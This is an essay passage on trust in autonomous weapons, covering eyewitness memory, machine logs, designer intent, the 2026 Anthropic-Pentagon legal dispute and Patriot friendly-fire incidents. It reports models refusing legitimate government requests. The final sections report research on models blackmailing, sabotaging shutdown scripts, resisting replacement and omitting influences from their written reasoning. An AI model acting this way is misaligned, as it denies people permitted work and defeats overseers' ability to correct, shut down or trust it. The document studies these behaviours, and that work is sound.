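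A later experiment with 861 sailors and marines at a US Navy survival school tested how easily other people can change such memories (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013, *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*). Each trainee spent about half an hour alone with an interrogator in a lit room and had to keep eye contact. The interrogators might slap trainees or slam them into a wall. About a day and a half later, the trainees answered questions and looked at nine photographs, none of which showed any of the interrogators.

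Some trainees received no misinformation. Others got leading questions, such as a request to describe a telephone that had not been in the room. A third group, in their cells about an hour after the interrogation, saw a photograph of a man who had not interrogated them. While they looked at it, a researcher asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket, but never said that the man in the photograph was the interrogator. A fourth group watched a video of a propaganda lecture they had all attended in the camp, and some versions had weapons added.

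| Misinformation | False memory | Without misinformation | With misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question | There was a telephone in the room | 10% | 98% |
| Leading question | The interrogator had a weapon | 3% | 27% |
| Photograph | The man in the photograph was the interrogator | 8% | 76% |
| Video with familiar instructors | Instructors at the lecture had weapons | 5% | 51% |

The figure for the telephone probably overstates the effect on memory. Someone asked to "describe the telephone" may assume there was one and go along with the question, and the researchers had no time to ask people whether they actually remembered it. The result for the photograph is harder to explain this way, because the trainees were free to answer that their interrogator was not in the array. Even without misinformation, 53% wrongly picked someone.

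Every trainee who got the interrogator's height wrong overestimated it, and every trainee who got the build wrong described a bigger person. Fear may have caused these errors, but the school also required trainees to bend their knees to stay shorter than the interrogator, which might explain the errors about height. If soldiers at a checkpoint make similar errors, a frightened sentry might honestly remember a small farmer as a large man.

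The 2013 experiment does not show that stress made people more suggestible, because every group went through the same interrogation and all the trainees had gone without food and sleep. Researchers disagree about how stress affects memory. *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* cites an analysis of 27 eyewitness studies, which found that high stress harms memory for the culprit and for details of the crime, but notes that findings from basic memory research don't always agree. *Correcting myths about stress and memory* says the evidence allows no strong conclusion about stress during an event. Wulff and Thomas (2021), in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, argue that stress affects attention, so some of the damage may happen before a memory forms, when a witness misses something important in plain view. They add that nobody had yet studied stress, attention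 and witness memory together.

Memories of combat also change over the years. *Consistency of memory for combat-related traumatic events in veterans* (Southwick and colleagues, 1997) followed 59 National Guard reservists who had served in the Gulf War. They answered the same 19 questions about traumatic events one month and two years after coming home. At two years, 88% changed at least one answer and 61% changed two or more. Reservists with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder at two years tended to change more answers from "no" to "yes". Southwick acknowledged in *Dr. Southwick and Colleagues Reply* that the study could not show which answers were right.

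These percentages are still consistent with roughly nine in ten answers staying the same. If each answer had an independent 10.5% chance of changing, about 88% of people would change at least one and about 61% would change two or more, which is what the researchers found. This makes the results easier to reconcile with an earlier study, cited in *Long Term Stability of Recall of Combat Exposure in Australian Vietnam Veterans*, which found Vietnam veterans' reports fairly reliable over two years. But an inquiry into a killing may depend on a single answer, such as whether the stranger raised his hand. If a camera recorded the hand and the file was kept, the video would be the same after two years.

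### Mistakes, lies and loyalty

A false report may be an honest mistake, or a lie to escape punishment or protect a comrade. The threat of punishment might deter lying, but it can't correct a false memory that the witness believes.

The Vincennes crew seem to have believed the aircraft was an F-14 when they fired, rather than inventing this later as an excuse. They addressed it as an "Iranian F-14" in a recorded radio warning before the shot, and the investigators accepted that the key people sincerely believed it was hostile. It is less clear whether anyone reported a descent before the shot, because the evidence for this seems to come mainly from testimony. Men who had just helped to kill 290 civilians had an obvious reason to remember the aircraft as diving, and they could have done so without lying.

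People who had no need to lie then repeated the error. A report from the ship later that day described the aircraft as descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, and the Pentagon publicly repeated that it had been descending. But crews on two nearby frigates had seen it flying level or climbing, according to officials who spoke anonymously to Reuters and confirmed a Washington Post report (*2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*, Los Angeles Times).

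Loyalty can stop soldiers from making a true report. Fewer than half of the troops in the Army's 2006 survey said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Loyalty might also spread honest errors. In the 2013 survival-school experiment, the altered video produced false memories of weapons in 51% of trainees when it showed instructors they knew, but in only 11% when it showed strangers. A squad that discusses a shooting afterwards could therefore agree on a false account without anyone lying, and investigators who later interview the soldiers separately may mistake that agreement for corroboration.

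A robot has no career to protect and no friends in the squad. The people who own it may have both.

### The digital trail

Heyns granted that designers could programme robots to leave a digital trail, which might allow better scrutiny of their actions than soldiers often receive. The Vincennes tapes show how valuable such a record can be, because technicians used them to reconstruct the flight second by second. Without the tapes, the inquiry would have had to weigh the accounts of several of the cruiser's crew, who agreed that the aircraft had descended, against accounts from the frigates.

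Robots could also report soldiers' violations, as Arkin suggests, but a robot that is poor at recognising them would make many false accusations. Suppose robots watch soldiers use force 1,000 times, and 20 of those uses are unlawful. Robots that catch 90% of the unlawful uses and wrongly flag 5% of the lawful ones would report 18 real violations and 49 false ones. Investigators could check each report against the recording, and soldiers are reluctant to report each other, so the system might still be worth having. But somebody also has to decide who receives the reports, because sending them only to the unit's commander won't help when the commander gave the order.

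Designers also decide what a machine records, and a log of actions leaves out the reasons for them. The Vincennes tapes captured altitudes and button presses but not which numbers an operator was looking at, which is one reason the false report of a descent remains unexplained. One operator pressed a button more than twenty times to assign a guidance radar to the airliner, but the system rejected the command because a colleague had not completed the authorisation. The tapes cannot show whether the operator was panicking or calmly repeating a drill.

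A simple robot could record part of the basis for its decision to fire. If it has a firing threshold, it can log that number and its estimate of the probability that a person is a combatant, which is more than most soldiers could reconstruct afterwards. If it shot a farmer carrying a hoe, the log might show an estimate of 95% and a threshold of 91%. An investigator would then know that the robot had followed its rule, but might not learn why the estimate was so high. If the estimate comes from a system that learned from examples, there may be no short explanation to record.

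Owners can also withhold, edit or delete a log. The Pentagon published the Vincennes inquiry with names and several passages blacked out. The investigators wanted the airliner's flight recorder, which they thought Iran was best placed to provide, but had to finish without it. At the checkpoint, the army would hold the robot's log, and the farmer's family would have to ask the army for it. One safeguard is to send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of each log as soon as the robot makes the log, so that any later edit is detectable. This would not force the army to record the right things or to release the logs.

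Despite their poor memories, human witnesses have the advantage of being able to talk to journalists even when an army withholds its recordings. Anonymous officials contradicted the Pentagon's account of the descent weeks before the Secretary of Defense approved the inquiry. An army that replaced its soldiers with robots would have better recordings, but fewer people could reveal their contents.

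### AI systems' accounts of themselves

A robot might also explain its actions in words. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can follow instructions, use software tools and write reports on their actions. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning can be incomplete, though it appears to give the reasons that an ordinary log lacks.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument that left out something that had influenced the answer.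 Both models are old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

The experiment did not involve a weapon, and a robot sentry might not use a language model. If it does, the army should keep the raw camera footage and sensor readings separate from any summary the model writes. The summary may omit that mud covered the camera when the stranger raised his hand, but an investigator can see the mud in the footage.

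## How designers' and users' purposes get into a machine

Suppose clear checkpoint footage and a complete log show that the robot shot the farmer because its firing threshold was 50%. Nothing malfunctioned. Somebody set that threshold, and the investigator will want to know who chose it and for what purpose. Carpenter, replying to Arkin, assumes that a machine carries other people's purposes in this way, but philosophers disagree about what that means and whether it is true.

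### Neutral tools and moral entities

On one familiar view, tools are neutral and only their users have purposes. The same rifle can defend a village or help to massacre it. If armed robots are like rifles, the farmer has reason to wonder only about the army that put the robot on the road, not about the robot itself.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson rejects this view in *Computer systems* (2006). She also denies that a computer could be a moral agent, meaning something responsible for what it does. She begins with a standard account of action, which has five conditions:

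1. An agent has mental states, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

A robot that shoots a stranger meets the last four conditions. Johnson thinks it fails the first, because an intention to act comes from freedom. She imagines two men with the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. One shoots her and the other doesn't, and the difference is that only one chose to. Johnson admits that this kind of freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some people reply that machines that learn can also be unpredictable, and so might be free in a similar sense. She answers that nobody can know whether a machine's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters for morality. That answer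 leaves the question open, so it doesn't quite support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

Johnson's argument about purposes doesn't depend on that conclusion. Designers set up an artifact to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, whereas a stone's properties come from nature. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who buried it meant to kill that child, but the designer decided that it would explode under any pressure above a certain level, whatever the source, and the soldiers decided where to put it. She concludes that the designer's intentions, the mine's built-in behavior, and the soldiers' intentions together produced the death. She calls the mine a moral entity but not a moral agent.

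Johnson thinks the same is true of machines that learn. She describes a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each one, and learns which methods of breaking in work best. After a while its designer and user may not know exactly how it works. She argues that it still "learns as it was programmed to learn", and that people who release such a program are taking a risk with consequences they can't foresee. That is a good reason to hold them responsible, but it doesn't tell the farmer much about what a learning machine will do, because designers' purposes reveal less about a machine's behaviour the more it learns for itself.

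*Computers as Surrogate Agents*, which Johnson wrote with the philosopher Thomas Powers, treats a computer as serving its user's interests in roughly the way that a lawyer or other representative serves a client's. Arkin's robot fits this description well, since it has no life or career of its own to protect. But its client at the checkpoint is the army, not the farmer. Lawyers also have duties to the court and may not lie for a client, whereas a robot has comparable limits only if somebody builds them in.

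In a 2020 article on embedding values in AI systems, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed that, roughly, a system embodies a value only if its designers meant it to serve that value and its design enables it to do so. If a robot's makers want to spare civilians but its camera can't tell a hoe from a rifle, the robot does not embody respect for civilians. Van de Poel also counts the people and institutions around an AI system as part of it, so the checkpoint's commander and rules of engagement would count too.

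Technology can also change what its users do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites search engines, whose ranking influences what people see, and quotes the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's term for such artifacts, "active mediators". A targeting program that presents twenty suspects every morning might similarly lead an officer to think of twenty attacks as a normal day's work. Brey (2014) would call such a program a "moral factor", a term for anything with moral implications in a network of people and things. The term avoids the argument about agency, although Brey thinks some future robots may be able to deliberate about morality.

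The view that tools are neutral is still partly right, but how far depends on the tool. One way to judge is by how much someone would have to change the tool to use it for the opposite purpose. A rifle needs no changes, while an ordinary landmine can't spare a child who steps on it, whoever buried it. An autonomous robot could be close to either, depending on which settings the user can change.

### Eight routes into the sentry

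Purposes can enter the checkpoint robot at several points, and different people may control each one.

Purposes first enter a machine through its requirements. Suppose the defence ministry's contract requires a robot to stop 99% of attackers but sets no limit on harm to anyone else. A robot that shot everybody on the road would meet those requirements. If the contract also allowed it to fire on at most one unarmed person in 10,000, the engineers would have to build a very different machine. The first contract could lead to farmers' deaths that the officials who wrote it never wanted, because it didn't limit harm to bystanders.

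Engineers then train the software to recognise threats, often with images that other people have labelled. If the labellers mark every young man carrying something long as a fighter, whether because of their instructions or a shared prejudice, the software will probably learn to do the same. Testing may not reveal the problem, because software that repeats the labellers' mistakes will score well on test images that the same people labelled.

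Designers' purposes also enter through the objective, the quantity that the software is designed to maximise in training or when it plans. Engineers might give it a point for every attacker it stops and deduct nothing for killing a civilian. K and the firing threshold in the earlier formula would then both be zero, so firing at anyone with any chance of being hostile would raise the robot's expected score. An objective can also lead to behaviour that its designers never intended.

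Designers can add hard rules that override everything else, as Arkin proposed with his ethical governor. For example, the robot might never fire at a person with raised hands, though this rule fails if the camera doesn't detect the hands. The same mechanism could just as strictly enforce a rule that anyone who crosses a painted line is hostile.

The firing threshold is a numerical setting. Other settings might include how close a stranger may come, how long the robot waits after a warning, and how many bystanders it may put at risk. An army's lawyers might approve these numbers, or a sergeant might change them on a laptop.

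Intelligence officers may supply a target list of faces, telephone numbers or types of vehicle. Replacing a list of bomb-makers with a list of journalists requires no engineering. A robot with better face recognition would then be more dangerous to the journalists.

The maker may also update the robot's software after the army has bought it. The army might test one version in spring and by autumn be using another that identifies threats differently. Armies retrain soldiers too, but retraining can't change how every soldier behaves overnight, as an update can with robots.

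Finally, a commander's orders in the field determine where the robot goes and what it is there to do. If the robot uses a language model, an order might be an ordinary sentence such as "keep the road clear". The robot then has to work out what the commander meant, and its interpretation will depend on its training as well as on the order.

Trusting "the designer" can therefore mean trusting a ministry, a labelling contractor, a software company and several parts of an army. If eight groups each had an independent 95% chance of doing their part well, all eight would succeed about 66% of the time. The chance of a good outcome might be higher, because a hard rule can make up for a careless threshold, or much lower, if one government controls most of the groups and wants civilians dead.

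Armies shape soldiers in similar ways. They choose recruits, drill them, tell them who the enemy is and give them orders, so a robot is not unusual in serving other people's ends. But a recruit arrives with about twenty years of upbringing that the army had no part in and can't erase. Depending on the recruit, that upbringing may include a horror of killing children or a hatred of the local people. A robot arrives with only what its makers and owners put in, deliberately or not.

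### One number in a targeting program

A user may be able to change a machine's conduct greatly without changing its software. Consider a hypothetical program that selects targets for armed drones over a town. It attacks if it estimates at least a 90% chance that the target is military and if the expected number of civilian deaths is no higher than a limit the commander enters. US forces have used a similar limit, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, to decide which strikes needed approval from someone more senior. In the invented example below, the program has identified six targets in one night, all of which meet the 90% threshold.

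| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Limit of 0 | Limit of 5 | Limit of 20 | Limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar on a hill | 0 | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Ammunition truck | 1 | Hold | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Mortar crew in a farmyard | 3 | Hold | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Junior fighter at home | 6 | Hold | Hold | Attack | Attack |
| Weapons workshop under flats | 14 | Hold | Hold | Attack | Attack |
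| Commander in an apartment block | 40 | Hold | Hold | Hold | Attack |
| Total expected civilian deaths | | 0 | 4 | 24 | 64 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 20 adds two targets and 20 expected civilian deaths. If every night were like this one, about 600 more civilians would die in a month. The code would be the same, and an engineer testing it would find that it worked correctly at every limit.

A limit on civilian deaths is also different from the rule of proportionality. With a limit of 20, the program would kill six civilians to reach one junior fighter without weighing their deaths against the military value of killing him. Designers could add an estimate of each target's military value, but somebody would have to choose those values too.

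The estimate of civilian deaths can hide a purpose as effectively as the limit can. Suppose the program counts only the people its cameras can see and misses half of those indoors and out. With a limit of 20, it would attack the commander's apartment block, recording 20 expected deaths when the true figure was 40. Undercounting by half has the same effect on its choices as doubling the limit, but it would be harder for an investigator to detect because every attack in the log would seem to follow the rules.

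### Choosing in advance

People often choose such settings days or months before an attack, in an office rather than at a checkpoint, which could be an advantage for robots. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, reports experiments with 1,225 participants on how acting through a machine affects people's choices. The experiments used social dilemmas, in which each person gains by being selfish but the group does best if everyone cooperates.

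In a hypothetical example of such a dilemma, four people have $10 each and can put any of it into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among them. Each ends up with $20 if everyone contributes everything, and with $10 if nobody contributes. But whatever the others do, each person gets more by keeping the $10. If the other three contribute everything, for example, the person who keeps the money ends up with $25, and the others get only $15 each.

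De Melo and colleagues mostly used dilemmas about autonomous vehicles. People who programmed their vehicles in advance chose more cooperatively than people who made the decisions as if they were driving. The researchers' explanation is that people writing a program notice the short-term reward for being selfish less. They also found the effect in a setting that didn't involve vehicles.

According to the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch said the result surprised the team because earlier work on people acting through human intermediaries had led them to expect more selfishness. Another experiment gives the finding some support. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups whose members let an artificial agent play for them cooperated more and avoided a shared loss more often.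 The improvement was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants also expected the agents to contribute less than they actually did.

These experiments apply fairly directly to the checkpoint. The soldier's short-term reward for shooting is survival. An officer who sets a threshold in an office is in no danger, and has time to think about the farmer and consult a lawyer. If the officer chooses 91% and the robot keeps to it, the robot acts on the officer's calmer judgement. Arkin emphasised that the machine has no fear. These experiments suggest that the person instructing it may also be less tempted by short-term rewards.

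There are reasons to doubt that the effect would carry over to war. Participants in a social dilemma belong to one group and gain from each other's restraint, whereas an officer who programmes caution into a sentry risks the army's robots, and perhaps its soldiers, to protect a foreign farmer who can offer nothing in return. Distance may also make the victim, and not only the reward, less salient, as Arkin himself feared with drone crews.

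The selfish choice in these experiments offered a tempting short-term reward. Governments sometimes commit atrocities for long-term goals, such as clearing a region of its inhabitants, and planning in advance would not remove that motive. Some experiments have also found that people cheat more when they can leave the cheating to a machine. So programming in advance probably helps against fear and greed in the moment, but there is little reason to expect it to help against atrocities that are government policy.

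In the vehicle experiments, people's own experience also influenced how they programmed their machines. A commander who has just lost two robots and a friend might well lower the threshold the next morning. An army could guard against this by making settings hard to change, for example by requiring approval from someone outside the unit. De Melo asked whether a search-and-rescue robot should "prioritize local civilians or focus on mission-critical assets". A cooperation game between volunteers can't show which an army would choose.

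### A maker and its customer disagree

The company that wrote the targeting program could have made it reject any limit above 5. The commander would then be using a machine that partly served the company's purposes, and might object. A similar dispute broke out in 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

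In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms of use allowed much that the ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not seem to see these limits as a danger at first. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years.

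These two limits were in the contract, not in the machine. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and the terms of use. Claude Gov has a much weaker second layer, which records risk scores for users' requests but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If an officer had used Claude Gov in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might never have known. The training, however, stayed with the model wherever the Pentagon used it.

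In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth also said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

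Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He objected to the purpose of mass surveillance of Americans, which he wrote was incompatible with democratic values and legal only where the law had not caught up with AI. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about competence. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough and would endanger both American troops and civilians.

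Amodei also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". He was comparing present machines with soldiers at their best, whereas Arkin had compared future machines with real troops. Amodei cited no evidence about how soldiers behave, and the 2006 survey suggests that their judgement was less dependable than he implied. Even so, his claim that Claude was not ready for this use is more credible than a rival's criticism would be, because his company stood to gain from selling the technology.

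The government carried out its threat. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and by 3 March Hegseth had formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, complained of a "policy preference" built into Claude, which Anthropic trains partly on a written constitution. The talks had been about contract terms, but this complaint was about the machine itself.

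Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the later appeals ruling to describe a memorandum in which Michael gave further reasons. He noted that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. According to press reports it submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had written that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Asking questions about an operation is different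 from objecting to it, but an army in the middle of one might understandably not care about the difference.

### Two rulings about trust

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. Lin ruled in California on 27 August 2026. By then the government had stopped relying on its main technical argument, that Anthropic had a back door into models the Pentagon was already using. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, whose inner workings people can't readily inspect. The district court concluded that the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic was "trust". The government said that it could not trust a company to protect the integrity of its models if that company criticised the government in the press.

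Lin found no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage Claude. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he labelled it a threat. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after the ban, saying "we are very close here", and was still discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model. She ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

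The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on 25 September under the other law, a 2018 act on supply chain security, and upheld that label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that a supplier could be a risk without any bad motive, saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the court read the statute's word "manipulate" broadly, as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, thinks this reading threatens any contractor that openly limits how customers use its products.

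Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. A designer's purposes can therefore get into a machine through updates. The Pentagon could avoid future changes by keeping an old version, but that version would soon be out of date, so to keep up it has to go on trusting whoever trains the next one.

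The majority also had some evidence that training could obstruct users. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California ruling describes such refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the company had acted maliciously. Refusing a legitimate request is a nuisance in disease research but could kill soldiers in battle, so the Pentagon had reason to worry even if Anthropic had meant no harm.

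The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the statute covered only subversive acts carried out by deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her distinction also matters for trust, because a customer can plan around a limit that the maker announces in a contract, or buy from someone else, but could first discover a limit hidden in the model's training in the middle of a battle.

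The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different labels under different statutes. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in her case. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse thought the full court would probably rehear it, so the September ruling may not be final.

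Neither court decided whether Claude was safe enough to control a weapon. The government had conceded that the model was no riskier than its rivals, and every company that trains a language model can shape the next version. Anthropic differed in its willingness to refuse. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the judges at the hearing in May suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could be enough to justify the supply-risk label. Anthropic would not rely on the Pentagon's promise to use Claude lawfully. In January Amodei had published an essay calling for a hard line against the abuse of AI within democracies. Each side judged the machine partly by whether it trusted the people making or using it, as Carpenter's argument would predict.

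The Pentagon has a serious argument that the government should make these decisions rather than a private company, because voters can remove a president but not a company's head. The appeals court's majority wrote that balancing the risks was a matter for the President and the Secretary of War. A maker that can build in a limit on killing can also build in something worse, and may be hard to catch. But people in other countries where the machines might be used can't vote out the president either.

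A maker's limits also protect people only while the customer needs that maker. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Huamani reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. A new supplier may insist on its own limits, but an army that can choose among suppliers can look for one whose purposes match the army's.

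## When a machine departs from what its designers meant

An army and its supplier can agree completely on what a machine should do and still get one that does something neither wanted. Arkin, who expects a robot to follow good rules, and Carpenter, who expects one to serve bad masters, both assume that the machine will do what people built it to do. If that assumption is wrong, the farmer may die even though everyone from the ministry to the sergeant wanted him to live.

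A robot sentry could depart from its designers' intentions in at least four ways:

1. A part fails or a sensor misreads the world. For example, the camera lens cracks, and the software takes the crack for a gun barrel.
2. The robot follows its rule exactly, but the designers specified the rule badly. They wrote that anyone running towards the barrier is hostile, and forgot about children.
3. The robot has learned an aim that differs from the intended one, which researchers call misalignment. It scored well in training whenever the road was quiet, so it now frightens everybody away.
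4. An enemy takes control of the robot or tricks it into firing.

These failures need different remedies, because better parts would prevent the misreading but would only make the robot follow a bad rule more reliably.

### Two aircraft over Iraq

The Patriot, an American air defence system that can fire automatically, has a long record of faults and badly specified rules. In the 1991 Gulf War, a software problem stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to a government audit quoted in The Register (2004). In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

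The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system queried the aircraft for the code that friendly aircraft send automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

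The computer had applied its rule correctly. The rule was very broad because the people who wrote it had based it on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted it. The British inquiry thought the rule should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Cove, an Australian Army website, concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them.

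A fault also contributed, as the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot lacked a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft were using, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the term there means that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

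Both the crew and the computer followed their instructions. A human made the final decision, but the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules.

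Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would have to check again before the system could fire. On 2 April, this precaution contributed to the next accident. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who led the Army's work on improving Patriot crews' vigilance after the shootings, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. Radar interference had produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired immediately. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

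Soldiers bear more of the blame in the official account. The military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. According to Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

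Two of the Patriots' eleven engagements in the invasion, or 18%, were therefore against friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas under Patriot protection. The Patriots wrongly shot down only about one flight in 20,000, and probably destroyed all nine missiles. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the shots wrong. The same would be true at a checkpoint where nearly everyone who approaches is a civilian.

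Humans made a similar mistake in the same war, when a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

### Machines that resist being switched off

Engineers could read the Patriot's rule and narrow it, but a machine that learns may have aims that nobody wrote down, such as staying switched on.

Instrumental convergence is a theoretical reason to expect this. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent pursuing it still exists. Suppose a robot sentry earns a point for every attacker it stops and nothing for its own survival. If it plans ahead, it would still try to avoid being destroyed, because it would lose all the points it could have earned later. If that raised the weight on its own loss from 1 to 31, its firing threshold in the earlier formula would fall from 91% to 24%, about the same as the frightened soldier's, even though nobody had designed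 it to feel fear.

Scholars disagree about how far the theory applies to real systems. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats it as a conditional claim and cites philosophers who argue that agents with different goals may take quite different steps toward them. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models resist being replaced or shut down.

In a well-known early test in 2025, Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they could discover a plan to replace them. Some models resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. In another well-known early test, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down before they had finished a task. Critics replied that the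 models had conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and might simply have followed the wrong one.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested for inconsistency instead. The researchers gave 23 models performance figures for an AI system already in use and a slightly better replacement. Each model judged the same figures twice, once in the role of each system. The researchers counted how often a model opposed the upgrade as the existing system but supported it as the replacement. Most models did so in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios, and the rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

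Models playing the existing system often invented costs of switching, then dismissed those costs when playing its replacement. A lawyer who changed clients would do much the same, so the test may partly measure how readily a model argues for its assigned role rather than any concern for its own survival. The bias was also strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, which is when the right answer is most debatable.

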